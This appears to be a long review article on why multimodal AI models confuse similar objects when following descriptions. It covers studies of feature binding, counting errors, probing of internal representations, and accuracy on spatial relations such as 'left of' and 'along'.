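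When a description was reworded, such as from "beside the bicycle" to "next to the bike", eight models chose the same object again 94 to 98 percent of the time. This fell to 78 to 89 percent when the new description used a different cue, such as "second from the left".

The new cue might simply be harder, however, which would lower the second figure even if the model's successes were otherwise closely linked. To allow for this, the researchers compared the observed rate of double success with two extremes. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates for two descriptions and $p_{12}$ is the rate at which both succeed, their index is

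$$\frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\min(p_1, p_2) - p_1 p_2}$$

The index is 0 if success on one description is unrelated to success on the other, and 1 if the two succeed together as often as their separate rates allow. It was between 0.57 and 0.77 for rewordings and between 0.06 and 0.34 for different cues.

A separate experiment with general multimodal models shows what this means in practice. Li and colleagues drew a numbered yellow box around every annotated object of the target's kind and asked the model for a number. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right for 77.3 percent of the shortest descriptions and 75.3 percent of the alternatives. If its errors on the two were independent, it would be right on both for

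$$0.773 \times 0.753 \approx 58.2\%$$

of targets. If it failed on the same targets each time, the figure would be 75.3 percent. The actual figure was 65.2 percent, which gives an index of 0.41. The published rates are enough to work out the other combinations:

| Result for a target | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both descriptions | 65.2% | 58.2% |
| Right on the shortest only | 12.1% | 19.1% |
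| Right on the alternative only | 10.1% | 17.1% |
| Wrong on both | 12.6% | 5.6% |

Some targets are hard however one describes them, since Gemini failed on both descriptions more than twice as often as independent errors would predict. But for 22 percent of targets, it succeeded with one description and failed with the other. In those cases, it could usually see the object well enough to choose it, and the boxes already marked the object's location, but it couldn't reliably work out which object the description meant. Lucky guesses account for some of the 22 percent, because guessing among a handful of boxes will sometimes give the right answer.

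GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, getting 70.8 percent of individual descriptions and 56.5 percent of pairs right. The two people who checked the dataset did a similar task, with every candidate labelled, and each was right at least 95 percent of the time.

Numbered boxes test more than selection, although Li and colleagues present them as a pure test of it. Qwen3.8-27B chose the right object for both descriptions of 69.8 percent of targets when it drew its own boxes and SAM 3 turned them into masks, but only 54.2 percent when it had to name a number. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure fell from 52.3 to 30.6 percent. Matching numbers to boxes in a crowded picture is evidently a separate task, so Gemini's scores may understate its ability to choose the right object.

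### Models respond to the wording

A model that ignored most of each description would also choose wrong objects. Li and colleagues ruled this out with two changes to the text. First, they replaced each description with the name of the object's kind, so that "the mug beside the lamp" became "mug". Mean IoU fell by 37 to 45 points in the four models they tested, so those models rely heavily on the rest of the phrase.

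The second change was the swap described earlier, which moved more than 90 percent of predictions toward another object of the same kind. The new masks fitted that object well, with a mean IoU of 77 to 81 percent. This test covered only 1,370 descriptions, because each image had to contain a second object with its own description. The high scores suggest that these cases were easier than average.

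Tumu and colleagues found that models given two spatial conditions sometimes met only one, often when the image contained several objects of the same kind. In one example, the target was a baseball player to the left of a black helmet and to the right of home plate. Every model that returned an answer chose a player who was left of the helmet but not right of the plate. A model that fails this way might well change its answer when the description changes, so a changed answer does not show that the model checked both conditions.

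### Prompts, reasoning and marks

Simple changes to the prompt barely helped the mask-drawing models on InstanceBench. Stating the kind of logic involved lowered mean IoU by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Asking the model to consider the candidates before answering had effects ranging from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.1. Li and colleagues also tried suppressing everything in the image except objects of the target's kind, which had effects ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

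These models specialise in masks, so the results don't rule out benefits from longer reasoning in general models. On GroundingME, thinking mode greatly improved one model's spatial scores, but the gains were smaller in a test with denser scenes. For that test, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026, *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*) asked multiple-choice questions about a feature of one described object, such as the colour of a particular person's bag. On average, the image contained 47.7 other objects of the same kind, although many were easy to tell apart from the target. On a subset of the questions, thinking raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 39.2 to 44.4 percent but left the 32B version at about 46 percent.

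GPT-5, the best model in the full test, correctly answered 52.8 percent of the questions about real photographs. People scored 89.3 percent, and always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 34.3 percent. When the researchers marked the target in the image instead of describing it, accuracy rose by about 15.5 points on average. Finding the right object was therefore a large part of the problem, but models still misread many features of marked objects.

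Cropping the image around the target also raised average accuracy across 13 open models, from 39.5 to between 48 and 49 percent. A crop both enlarges the target and removes some distractors, so the gain could come from either or both. Mundra and colleagues also greyed out or painted over distractors, and accuracy improved.

These repairs work only if someone already knows where the target is. Marking every candidate avoids that problem, but the Qwen results on InstanceBench show that it can make selection worse.

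### Training on the missing skill

Training produced clearer gains. Li and colleagues trained three versions of each of two older specialised models, LAVT and DETRIS, using the same 930 images, masks and number of steps, and changing only the descriptions. One version used the original RefCOCO descriptions, another used descriptions written for InstanceBench, and the third used half of each.

| Model | Training descriptions | Good masks for all descriptions | All-target-ID |
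|---|---|---|---|
| LAVT | Original | 13.8% | 26.0% |
| LAVT | Half and half | 18.7% | 32.3% |
| LAVT | InstanceBench | 20.8% | 33.5% |
| DETRIS | Original | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| DETRIS | Half and half | 32.1% | 42.0% |
| DETRIS | InstanceBench | 31.3% | 41.2% |

Because the pictures were identical, the gains must come from the descriptions. Ordinary descriptions give a model little practice at ranking, excluding and relating similar objects, and even a small amount helps. However, the same process produced the training and test descriptions, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with their style. Both models still failed on at least one description for more than half of the targets.

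Work on drones supports the case for training in a more practical setting. In *Reaching Is Not Finding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that fly to an object described by its position near named streets and buildings, such as a dark red car on a certain street. One of the best, HETT, succeeded in 25.9 percent of flights. In two thirds of its failures, the drone reached the right area and had the target in its final view, but stopped too far from it.

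The researchers added a last step in which Qwen3-VL-4B chose the target from the final view. To help the model, they tried drawing the named landmarks on the view, training it on 60,000 automatically generated examples, and doing both.

| | Landmarks not drawn | Landmarks drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| With training | 43.5% | 51.3% |

The landmarks added 2.2 points without training and 7.8 with it. The untrained model tended to mistake a mark for the answer. An extra yellow box around a distractor lowered the untrained model's success rate from 38.2 to 31.2 percent but had almost no effect on the trained model. Telling the untrained model that the marks were only landmarks made little difference.

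Neither a larger model nor a sharper image could replace this training. An 8B version scored only half a point higher than the 4B version, and numbering the candidates worked no better than asking once for a box. In most of the remaining errors with the target in view, the model still chose a similar object near the right landmark. Every description in this test comes with landmarks on a map, so the method would not help pick out one of five mugs on an unmapped desk.

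Two other approaches address the choice among candidates more directly. Rex-Thinker, as described in *FORUM*, learns to list the candidates and check each one against the description. *FORUM* itself combines the answers of models from different families without training them, which can correct an error only if the other models don't choose the same wrong object.

### Look-alikes and misplaced confidence

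A model that can't tell which object the user means could ask, or at least report that it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether models do this, using recorded games in which a person tells an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. Only the person sees the finished pattern, and only the model sees the 24 pieces, many of which are similar.

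The researchers replayed individual turns to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with three sets of pieces. In the first set, nothing resembled the target. The second was the set from the original game. In the third, the researchers added five look-alikes, for example more spirals when the target was a spiral. The instruction stayed the same throughout. In a separate request, they asked each model to spread its belief over the 24 pieces as probabilities $p_i$, and measured its uncertainty as

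$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

This is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one piece, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it splits the probability equally between two pieces, and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if it splits it equally among six.

With pictures of the pieces, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points at each step from the distinct set to the confusable one. Uncertainty rose by only 0.05 to 0.06 per step, and the models placed a piece about as often as before. Vaguer instructions raised uncertainty much more, by 0.31 to 0.51 for each step from a full description of the piece towards "Place the next piece", and the models more often declined to act.

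The fall in accuracy is weak evidence of poor selection, because "Place the spiral piece" identifies one piece in the distinct set but may fit six in the confusable one. Even a perfect listener could then only guess. Accuracy fell more steeply, by 16 to 25 points per step, when the researchers replaced the pictures with written lists of the pieces, so poor vision can't be the main cause.

The models' confidence is harder to justify, because a listener who noticed six equally good matches would become much less certain, whereas these models mostly shifted probability from one piece to another. The most probable piece changed between the distinct and confusable sets of pictures on 38 percent of turns. In 79 percent of those changes, the new top piece was one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15 percent by chance. Its probability was almost as high as that of the piece it replaced.

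The models also produced few clarifying questions or expressions of doubt. On the original pictures, these appeared on 3.5 percent of turns for GPT-4.1, 6.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 16.7 percent for GPT-5. Only GPT-5's questions were noticeably more frequent on turns where the AI player in the original game had chosen the wrong piece.

People had trouble catching the resulting mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded turns from games in which the person couldn't see the model's board, and asked them what they would do next.

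| What participants received | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
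| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, which was often vague and sometimes just repeated the person's own words, participants couldn't tell correct placements from incorrect ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Adding warnings that expressed doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 warnings fell on correct placements, and participants accepted only 49 percent of those, compared with 87 percent when they saw the same placements without a warning.

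## Why similar objects interfere: binding and counting

A model can respond to every word of a description and outline objects neatly, yet still pick a similar object instead of the one described. Cognitive scientists have for decades studied a similar problem in human vision, called the binding problem, which is how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object. The problem arises because the same groups of cells in the visual cortex respond to a given feature, such as a colour or an orientation, in every object in view.

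Suppose an image contains a red circle and a green square. A system that detects only individual features would register red, green, circle and square. A green circle and a red square would produce the same list, so the system might report a red square that isn't there. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction. There are only two ways to match two colours to two shapes, but 5! = 120 ways to match five colours to five shapes, so a guess is much less likely to be right when there are more objects.

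A separate detector for every combination of colour and shape would prevent the mix-up. But eight colours and eight shapes would then need 64 detectors instead of 16, and what the model learned about red circles would not apply to red squares. Sharing detectors across combinations avoids both problems but lets objects interfere with each other.

Anne Treisman's 1980 feature integration theory proposes that people avoid this interference by attending to one location at a time. They attend to the circle's location, which picks out "red" and "circle", and then move to the square. People who have to answer quickly can't do this and make more mistakes. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that multimodal models process all image patches in parallel, without an explicit step that selects a location. It also distinguishes binding errors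 from invented objects, since a model can report something absent without mixing up any features.

### Errors that grow with shared features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) applied this account to multimodal models in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. They predicted that errors would depend on how many features the objects share as well as on the number of objects. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini 1.5 model on simple flat and three-dimensional shapes.

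The first task was visual search. In the easy version, the model had to say whether a group of red circles included a green one. In the hard version, it looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Images had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half had no target. All four models were perfect on the easy version with any number of distractors. On the hard version, their accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and much lower with more. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors.

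In the second task, the models counted up to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply from six onward. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lowest when all were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. Four image generators had a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of animals or foods.

The third task measured feature overlap more directly. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. The desk in the earlier example contains such a set:

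- the small red mug and the large red mug share a colour
- the small red mug and the small blue mug share a size
- a mix-up could produce a large blue mug that doesn't exist

The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

In the last task, the models compared pairs of shapes, and the researchers showed the pairs either together in one image or in separate images. With separate images, the share of problems in which GPT-4V reported every feature correctly rose from 85 to 100 percent, and GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the relation within a pair rose from 88 to 98 percent. Separation should reduce interference between pairs, but the gains could also have come from each pair getting more visual tokens.

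Campbell and colleagues liken these limits to those of rapid human vision. People can judge about four to six objects at a glance, and they make more errors in the hard kind of search when they have to hurry. The resemblance is suggestive, but the human figures come from earlier research, not from people looking at the same images. The prompts also told the models to describe each object before giving a total, so the models were handling the objects one at a time in words rather than giving snap answers.

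### What happens inside the models

Campbell and colleagues mostly tested commercial models, whose internal values they couldn't examine. Later studies of open models support parts of their account. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors for single coloured letters. If the model uses shared features, its vector for a red L should partly resemble those for a red T and a green L. The similarities between vectors correlated at 0.93 with this prediction, compared with 0.63 for a prediction based on a separate code for each combination of colour and letter.

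They then gave the model images of 50 objects in which a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model directed most of its attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Similarly, a request for the small red mug could draw attention to the large red mug and the small blue one.

But models do have a way to bind features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. To complete the caption, the model first computed the remaining object's position, most clearly around layer 19, and later layers used that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Swapping the position signals of two objects made the model retrieve the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93 to 99 percent.

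These position signals were weaker when the objects shared colours and shapes. To test whether this caused errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak signal with an average taken from images of more distinct objects, using the same target position:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

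The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that weak position signals cause some of the errors, but it isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing the target's position in advance. This model can bind features through location, but similar objects make that mechanism less reliable. Assouel and colleagues tested only one model and don't know why the signals weaken.

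The predicted effect of variety on counting has held up less well. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, had four open models count one to nine objects on a white background:

| Objects | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B | InternVL2-4B | InternVL2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, same shape | 90.6% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Different colours, same shape | 92.3% | 71.9% | 39.9% | 29.8% |
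| Same colour, different shapes | 67.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 24.2% |
| Different colours and shapes | 79.3% | 71.5% | 34.6% | 26.5% |

None of the four models scores lowest in the first row and highest in the last, as they would if interference from shared features drove these errors. Variety in colour usually helped, but variety in shape usually hurt, and Qwen3-VL-8B counted identical objects 11 points better than objects that all differed. Each figure rests on only about 234 test images, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the 11-point gap is harder to dismiss. Greater similarity therefore doesn't always make counting harder. This doesn't overturn the search and description findings, which concern combinations of features.

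### Counting stones on a Go board

Counting identical objects tests only whether a model can keep them apart and count each one once. If all five mugs are red, swapping their colours changes nothing, so an illusory conjunction can't cause a wrong total.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, asked where this process fails. They trained a very small multimodal model from scratch to control everything it learned. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in images of Go boards. White stones were distractors, and each stone fitted exactly into one image patch.

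The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones. With 50 or more, its accuracy fell to zero, although it still counted up to 99 characters in text without error. Its wrong answers clustered on a few values, such as 49, 5 and 6, or were empty.

To find out whether the stones were still distinct inside the model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal values. The probe decided whether each of the board's 361 patches contained a black stone, and the researchers added up its decisions:

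$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vision encoder's vector for patch $i$, and $f(z_i)$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 otherwise. Suppose a board has 75 stones. If the probe finds 75 and the model answers "49", the vision error is 0 and the language error is 26. The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but its totals were correct up to 120.

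This shows that the encoder kept the stones apart, but not that the number 75 existed anywhere in the model, because the researchers did the adding. A second task gives better evidence that the model represented quantities. It received a board and a list of characters and had to output whether their quantities matched. It could make this comparison for many quantities that it couldn't output as a number. For 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, though its accuracy declined over the range and fell to chance above 99.

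The model also used the information that the probe detected. When the researchers hid the patches of one to four stones, the model's answer nearly always fell by the number hidden. With five, it did so about three quarters of the time. Counting stones and counting characters mostly relied on different attention heads, with no overlap in 74 percent of cases. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model never learned a single number system for images and text.

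Parts of the study were repeated with Qwen3-VL-32B, because a tiny model that has never had to answer "75" about an image might fail for reasons that don't apply to larger models. On boards of 6 by 6 positions, Qwen's accuracy fell quickly above five stones and approached zero by 15. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The model's own counts of stones varied widely, while its counts of characters were usually off by one at most.

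These boards are close to ideal for an encoder because no stone overlaps another or crosses a patch border. The results show that a model can fail to count objects even when its encoder has separated them, but not that encoders separate objects equally well in a crowded photograph.

### Two sources of counting error

El-Shangiti and colleagues avoided the problem of adding up patches by probing a single vector, the one at the last token of the prompt. From that vector, one probe learned to predict the true count, another the model's own answer, and a third whether that answer would be wrong.

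Most types of probe recovered the true count well, with scores above 80 percent on average and nearly perfect scores for Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe that had to place the count on one straight scale did poorly, especially in later layers. Probes could recover the true count in earlier layers than they could recover the model's eventual answer.

The researchers conclude that counting errors have at least two sources:

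- The answer that the model writes doesn't always match the count that its intermediate values contain.
- Even when those values already support the model's wrong answer, they can correspond more closely to the correct one.

For the second point, they compared the directions that the two count probes used in the model's internal space. The score is 1 if the probes use the same directions and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The more flexible probes scored near 0, so information about the true count has little connection to the information that predicts the answer. The paper doesn't separate the errors by source. Both sources arise after the model has encoded the objects.

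A probe can find information that a model never uses, so El-Shangiti and colleagues also changed the internal vector $x$ of InternVL2-1B:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(x) \cdot d$$

The direction $d$ leads from the model's wrong count towards the true one, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ scales it to the size of the vector. On images with different colours and shapes, this change raised accuracy from about 27 to 46 percent. Random directions had little effect when the change was weak and lowered accuracy as it grew stronger. Very strong changes hurt accuracy even in the right direction. Choosing $d$ requires the correct count, so the experiment is a test of causation and not a way to improve the model.

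Their practical method uses the error probe. When the probe predicts that a count is wrong, the software tells the model that its answer is definitely wrong and asks again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average across the models and datasets, and by up to 15.6. The largest gain, for InternVL2-4B on varied objects, came mostly from asking again. Accuracy rose from 34.6 to 50.2 percent with the probe and to 50.9 percent when the software challenged every answer. The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B on the same images. Challenging every answer lowered its accuracy from 26.5 to 23.5 percent, while challenging only the answers the probe flagged raised it to 31.8 percent. None of these tests used more than nine objects.

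Two more studies locate the problem late in the process. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, studied seven models and traced their errors to the step that turns the last layer's values into an answer. Retraining only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21 percent. *RepProbe* (2026) found a similar problem in counting repeated actions in video. A probe no more powerful than the model's own output layer recovered the count much more accurately than the model reported it. The model's answers instead tended towards a few preferred numbers.

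### Do models merge similar objects?

In the counting studies, the model still represents the objects separately when it gives the wrong total. This is evidence, at least for simple images, that these mistakes don't come from the model literally merging five similar mugs into one blurred impression.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested the encoder on combinations of features. They placed 18 coloured shapes in each image without overlap, and trained probes to detect which of 64 possible colour-shape combinations were present. If $O$ is the set of combinations in the image and $Z$ is the encoder's output, the share of binding information in that output is

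$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the combinations before the probe reads the output and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. In these images the uncertainty was 39.9 bits. When the probe could read the vectors of all the patches in DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, only 3.1 bits remained, so those vectors held about 92 percent of the information.

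DINOv2 also produces one vector that summarises the whole image. The best probe recovered only 48.5 percent of the information from this vector, so it is fair to describe its contents as merged. However, most multimodal language models receive the patch vectors instead.

In harder images, overlap and lost detail may cause some real merging before the language model receives anything. Huang and colleagues tested how much binding information they could recover from a summary of the image rather than its separate patches, counting only information that knowledge of the features alone couldn't supply. They recovered 59 percent when objects overlapped little and 45 percent when overlap was greatest. For another encoder, CLIP, raising the input resolution increased this share from 48 to 56 percent on simple coloured shapes.

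A probe also has an easier task than the language model, because researchers train it to answer one question, while the model must retrieve the right combination for whatever the user asks. On clean images, the main difficulty seems to be using the objects' separate encodings correctly rather than producing them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding in InstanceBench that models often drew a mask that clearly belonged to another object of the same kind as the target.

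### Adding lines to the image

If interference comes from handling many objects at once, dividing the image might help. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four bands, and told the model to scan the image in order. The method needs no training and only one request.

Each cell in the table gives the result for the original image, then the result with lines. The search score combines accuracy on images with and without the target, so a model that always answers "absent" gets zero.

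| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting, flat shapes | 12.0% → 38.8% | 8.5% → 10.7% | 6.3% → 19.1% | 5.8% → 40.8% |
| Counting, photographs | 29.8% → 35.7% | 2.1% → 6.4% | 29.2% → 31.7% | 18.9% → 17.3% |
| Spatial relations, photographs | 69.4% → 77.4% | 37.4% → 46.2% | 58.7% → 66.8% | 80.1% → 77.0% |
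| Errors per description, flat shapes | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |

The gains were uneven. Lines greatly improved search for GPT-4o and Claude but barely helped Llama, and they made Llama's descriptions worse. On photographs, the counting gains were small, and Qwen lost accuracy on both tasks.

Qwen's large gain in counting shapes is also suspicious. With lines, it was right on 77 percent of images with 20 objects, but on only 10 percent with 18 and 13 percent with 14. A model that was really counting should be right slightly more often with 18 objects than with 20. A tendency to answer with certain numbers would explain the pattern better.

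In a separate comparison on GPT-4o, Izadi and colleagues varied the markings:

| Markings | Counting | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 0.48 |
| Horizontal lines with numbers | 31.6% | 0.73 |
| Horizontal lines without numbers | 19.1% | 0.70 |
| Vertical lines | 16.7% | 0.76 |
| Grid | 17.4% | 0.72 |

Every arrangement of lines improved search, but only numbered rows improved counting much. The numbers may help the model keep its place as it adds up the rows. A grid gave the worst descriptions, with 2.43 errors compared with 1.81 for the plain image, so more structure isn't always better. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step without lines was less effective than adding lines on every task.

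### Handling objects one at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied models that write the coordinates of each object in turn before answering, which is closer to the human strategy. They began with Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the matching object, although it had never been trained on where to direct its attention.

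A few attention heads in layer 19 largely controlled this search. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. Moving its attention back to an earlier object didn't make it start again from there. The model evidently follows an internal order and keeps some record of the objects it has covered.

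The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search and count. One version learned to give only the answer, while the other learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. For search, they used 2,000 training images of 50 objects, with at most one target per image, and tested both versions on new combinations of colour and shape.

Both versions were nearly perfect with one target. With more targets, only the pointing version stayed accurate, even though extra targets should make it easier to find one. The other version had probably learned a pattern specific to its training images. Pointing also shifted attention from the distractors to the target.

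For counting, the training images contained at most 10 objects and the test images contained 11 to 15. The answer-only version's accuracy fell to zero on the test images, while the pointing version still counted well, including when the variety of colours and shapes differed from that in its training images. This supports Campbell and colleagues' prediction that ordinary training on images of many objects might remove binding errors only by making models generalize less well.

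The pointing version also received more information in training, since its examples included every object's location and description. But the extra descriptions weren't enough on their own, since models did worse when the researchers replaced the coordinates with dots or put each description before its coordinates. This may explain why the models in Campbell and colleagues' tests still made errors when they described objects one by one. A list that reads "red mug, red mug, red mug" doesn't show which mugs it covers, whereas coordinates make every entry different.

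The results on photographs were weaker. After training on 21,699 images, the pointing version again counted larger numbers of objects more accurately than the answer-only version, but both counted poorly even for the numbers they had trained on. Pointing can't recover an object that the model fails to detect, and the list of points grows with the number of objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model for each task on generated lists of points, and they doubt that this would be feasible for a much broader range of tasks. They also didn't test descriptions that depend on a reference object. A model asked to find "the mug left of the laptop" could list all five mugs correctly and would still have to compare each one's position with the laptop's.

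## Position relative to a reference object: which relations fail

A model asked to find "the mug left of the laptop" has to compare each mug's position with the laptop's, even after it has located every mug. "Left of" requires one of the simpler comparisons, and other relations require different ones.

### What each kind of relation requires

| Kind of relation | Example | What the model has to work out |
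|---|---|---|
| Direction | The mug left of the laptop | Which of two positions lies further along an axis |
| Containment and contact | The pen in the mug | Whether one object encloses or touches the other |
| Nearness | The mug near the lamp | Whether a distance is short for this scene |
| Motion or course | The cable running along the wall | How the path or shape of one object follows another |
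| Facing | The chair facing the window | Where an object's front is and what lies in that direction |

Direction is the easiest to write down. If the target's centre is at $(x_T, y_T)$ and the reference object's at $(x_R, y_R)$, counted from the top left corner of the picture, then

$$\text{left of: } x_T < x_R \qquad\qquad \text{above: } y_T < y_R$$

"Behind" and "in front of" are directions too, but they depend on depth, which a photograph shows only through cues such as overlap and relative size.

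The other kinds of relation can't be judged just by comparing two numbers. A mug in front of a bowl can overlap it in the picture as much as a mug inside the bowl. Nearness has no fixed threshold: a mug 30 centimetres from the lamp is near it if the other mugs are a metre away, but perhaps not if one of them touches the lamp. Words for motion or path cover the arrangements that vary most in appearance. Tumu and colleagues give the example of "around", which describes both a napkin that wraps a hot dog and is half hidden by it, and a white frame that surrounds a mirror in full view.

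A position in the image frame, as in "the mug on the left", needs no reference object. The small red mug in the desk photograph is centred at pixel 1,500 of 4,000, so it is on the left of the picture. If the laptop were centred at pixel 700, the mug would still be on the left of the picture but to the right of the laptop. A model that confuses the two ideas is often still correct, because when two objects sit at random places across a picture, the one further left is in the left half 75 percent of the time.

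### How matched photographs exposed guessing

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, removed such shortcuts by photographing the same objects in different arrangements. Their What'sUp test has 205 sets of four photographs. One set shows a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. Others show one object in front of, behind, left of and right of another. For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

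The design allows three scores. The ordinary one counts single photographs. The pair score gives credit only if the model is right on two photographs with opposite relations, such as "on" and "under", and the set score only if it is right on all four. These are results for the sets with a table or chair:

| Model | Single photographs | Opposite pairs | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, trained to answer questions about images | 57.8% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
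| XVLM 16M | 50.7% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

A model that always answers "on" gets a quarter of the photographs right but none of the pairs. CLIP's pair score was far below random guessing, so its answers must have depended very little on where the object was. BLIP's scores imply that it got exactly one of the two pairs right in about 85 percent of the sets. It could probably tell "on" from "under" but not left from right, although the published scores aren't broken down by preposition. People scored 100 percent on a sample of the photographs.

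Four versions of CLIP averaged 31 percent accuracy on prepositions. The photographs themselves didn't cause the errors, because the same versions were right every time when the researchers recoloured the objects and offered captions that differed only in colour.

Kamath and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data. In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, only about 0.2 percent of captions use a common spatial preposition in a spatial sense. "To the left of" appears in about five captions per million, and whose left is meant varies from caption to caption. But training CLIP on four million captions with prepositions raised its average score by only 0.4 points. When the researchers added copies of these captions with the preposition reversed, CLIP couldn't learn to tell the true caption from the false one, even on its training data.

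VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning), another test from 2023, has about 10,000 items with two possible answers each. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) gives its best original result as 70.1 percent, by the model LXMERT. VSR uses existing photographs, in which mugs are usually on tables, so the model may have got some answers right by knowing what is typical. Kamath and colleagues cite a similar test, VALSE, on which a language model that saw no images scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions.

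These scores come from models that are now several generations old, most of which matched images with captions and didn't hold conversations. The results still matter for test design because they show that a high score on single images can hide an almost complete failure to distinguish a relation from its opposite.

### Accuracy by kind of relation

Tumu and colleagues tested newer models on drawing a box around the described object, a task closer to everyday use. The overall scores given earlier come from the 12,586 test expressions of CopsRef, which average 14.4 words. The next table covers the 3,787 with exactly one relation. It replaces the researchers' labels "directional" (for motion) and "projective" (for words such as "left of") with plainer names.

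| Kind of relation | Expressions | MGA-Net | Grounding DINO | LLaVA | DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image frame ("on the left") | 56 | 70.2% | 82.1% | 44.6% | 47.4% | 80.7% |
| Containment and contact ("in", "on", "with") | 1,054 | 67.3% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 59.9% | 72.9% |
| Side or attachment ("against", "on the edge") | 14 | 52.4% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
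| Nearness ("near", "by") | 217 | 62.8% | 80.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 71.9% |
| Direction ("left of", "above", "behind") | 2,361 | 64.1% | 69.1% | 36.2% | 34.6% | 70.5% |
| Motion or course ("along", "through") | 29 | 52.9% | 65.5% | 27.6% | 41.4% | 70.7% |
| Unclassified ("next to", "enclosing") | 56 | 63.1% | 75.0% | 35.7% | 30.4% | 68.8% |

Motion had the lowest average across the five models, at 51.6 percent, and Tumu and colleagues conclude that it is the hardest kind. They suggest that motion looks too different from picture to picture for models to learn a common pattern. The explanation is reasonable, but the ranking could easily change, because direction averaged only 3.3 points higher, at 54.9 percent, and with 29 expressions a single extra success adds 3.4 points.

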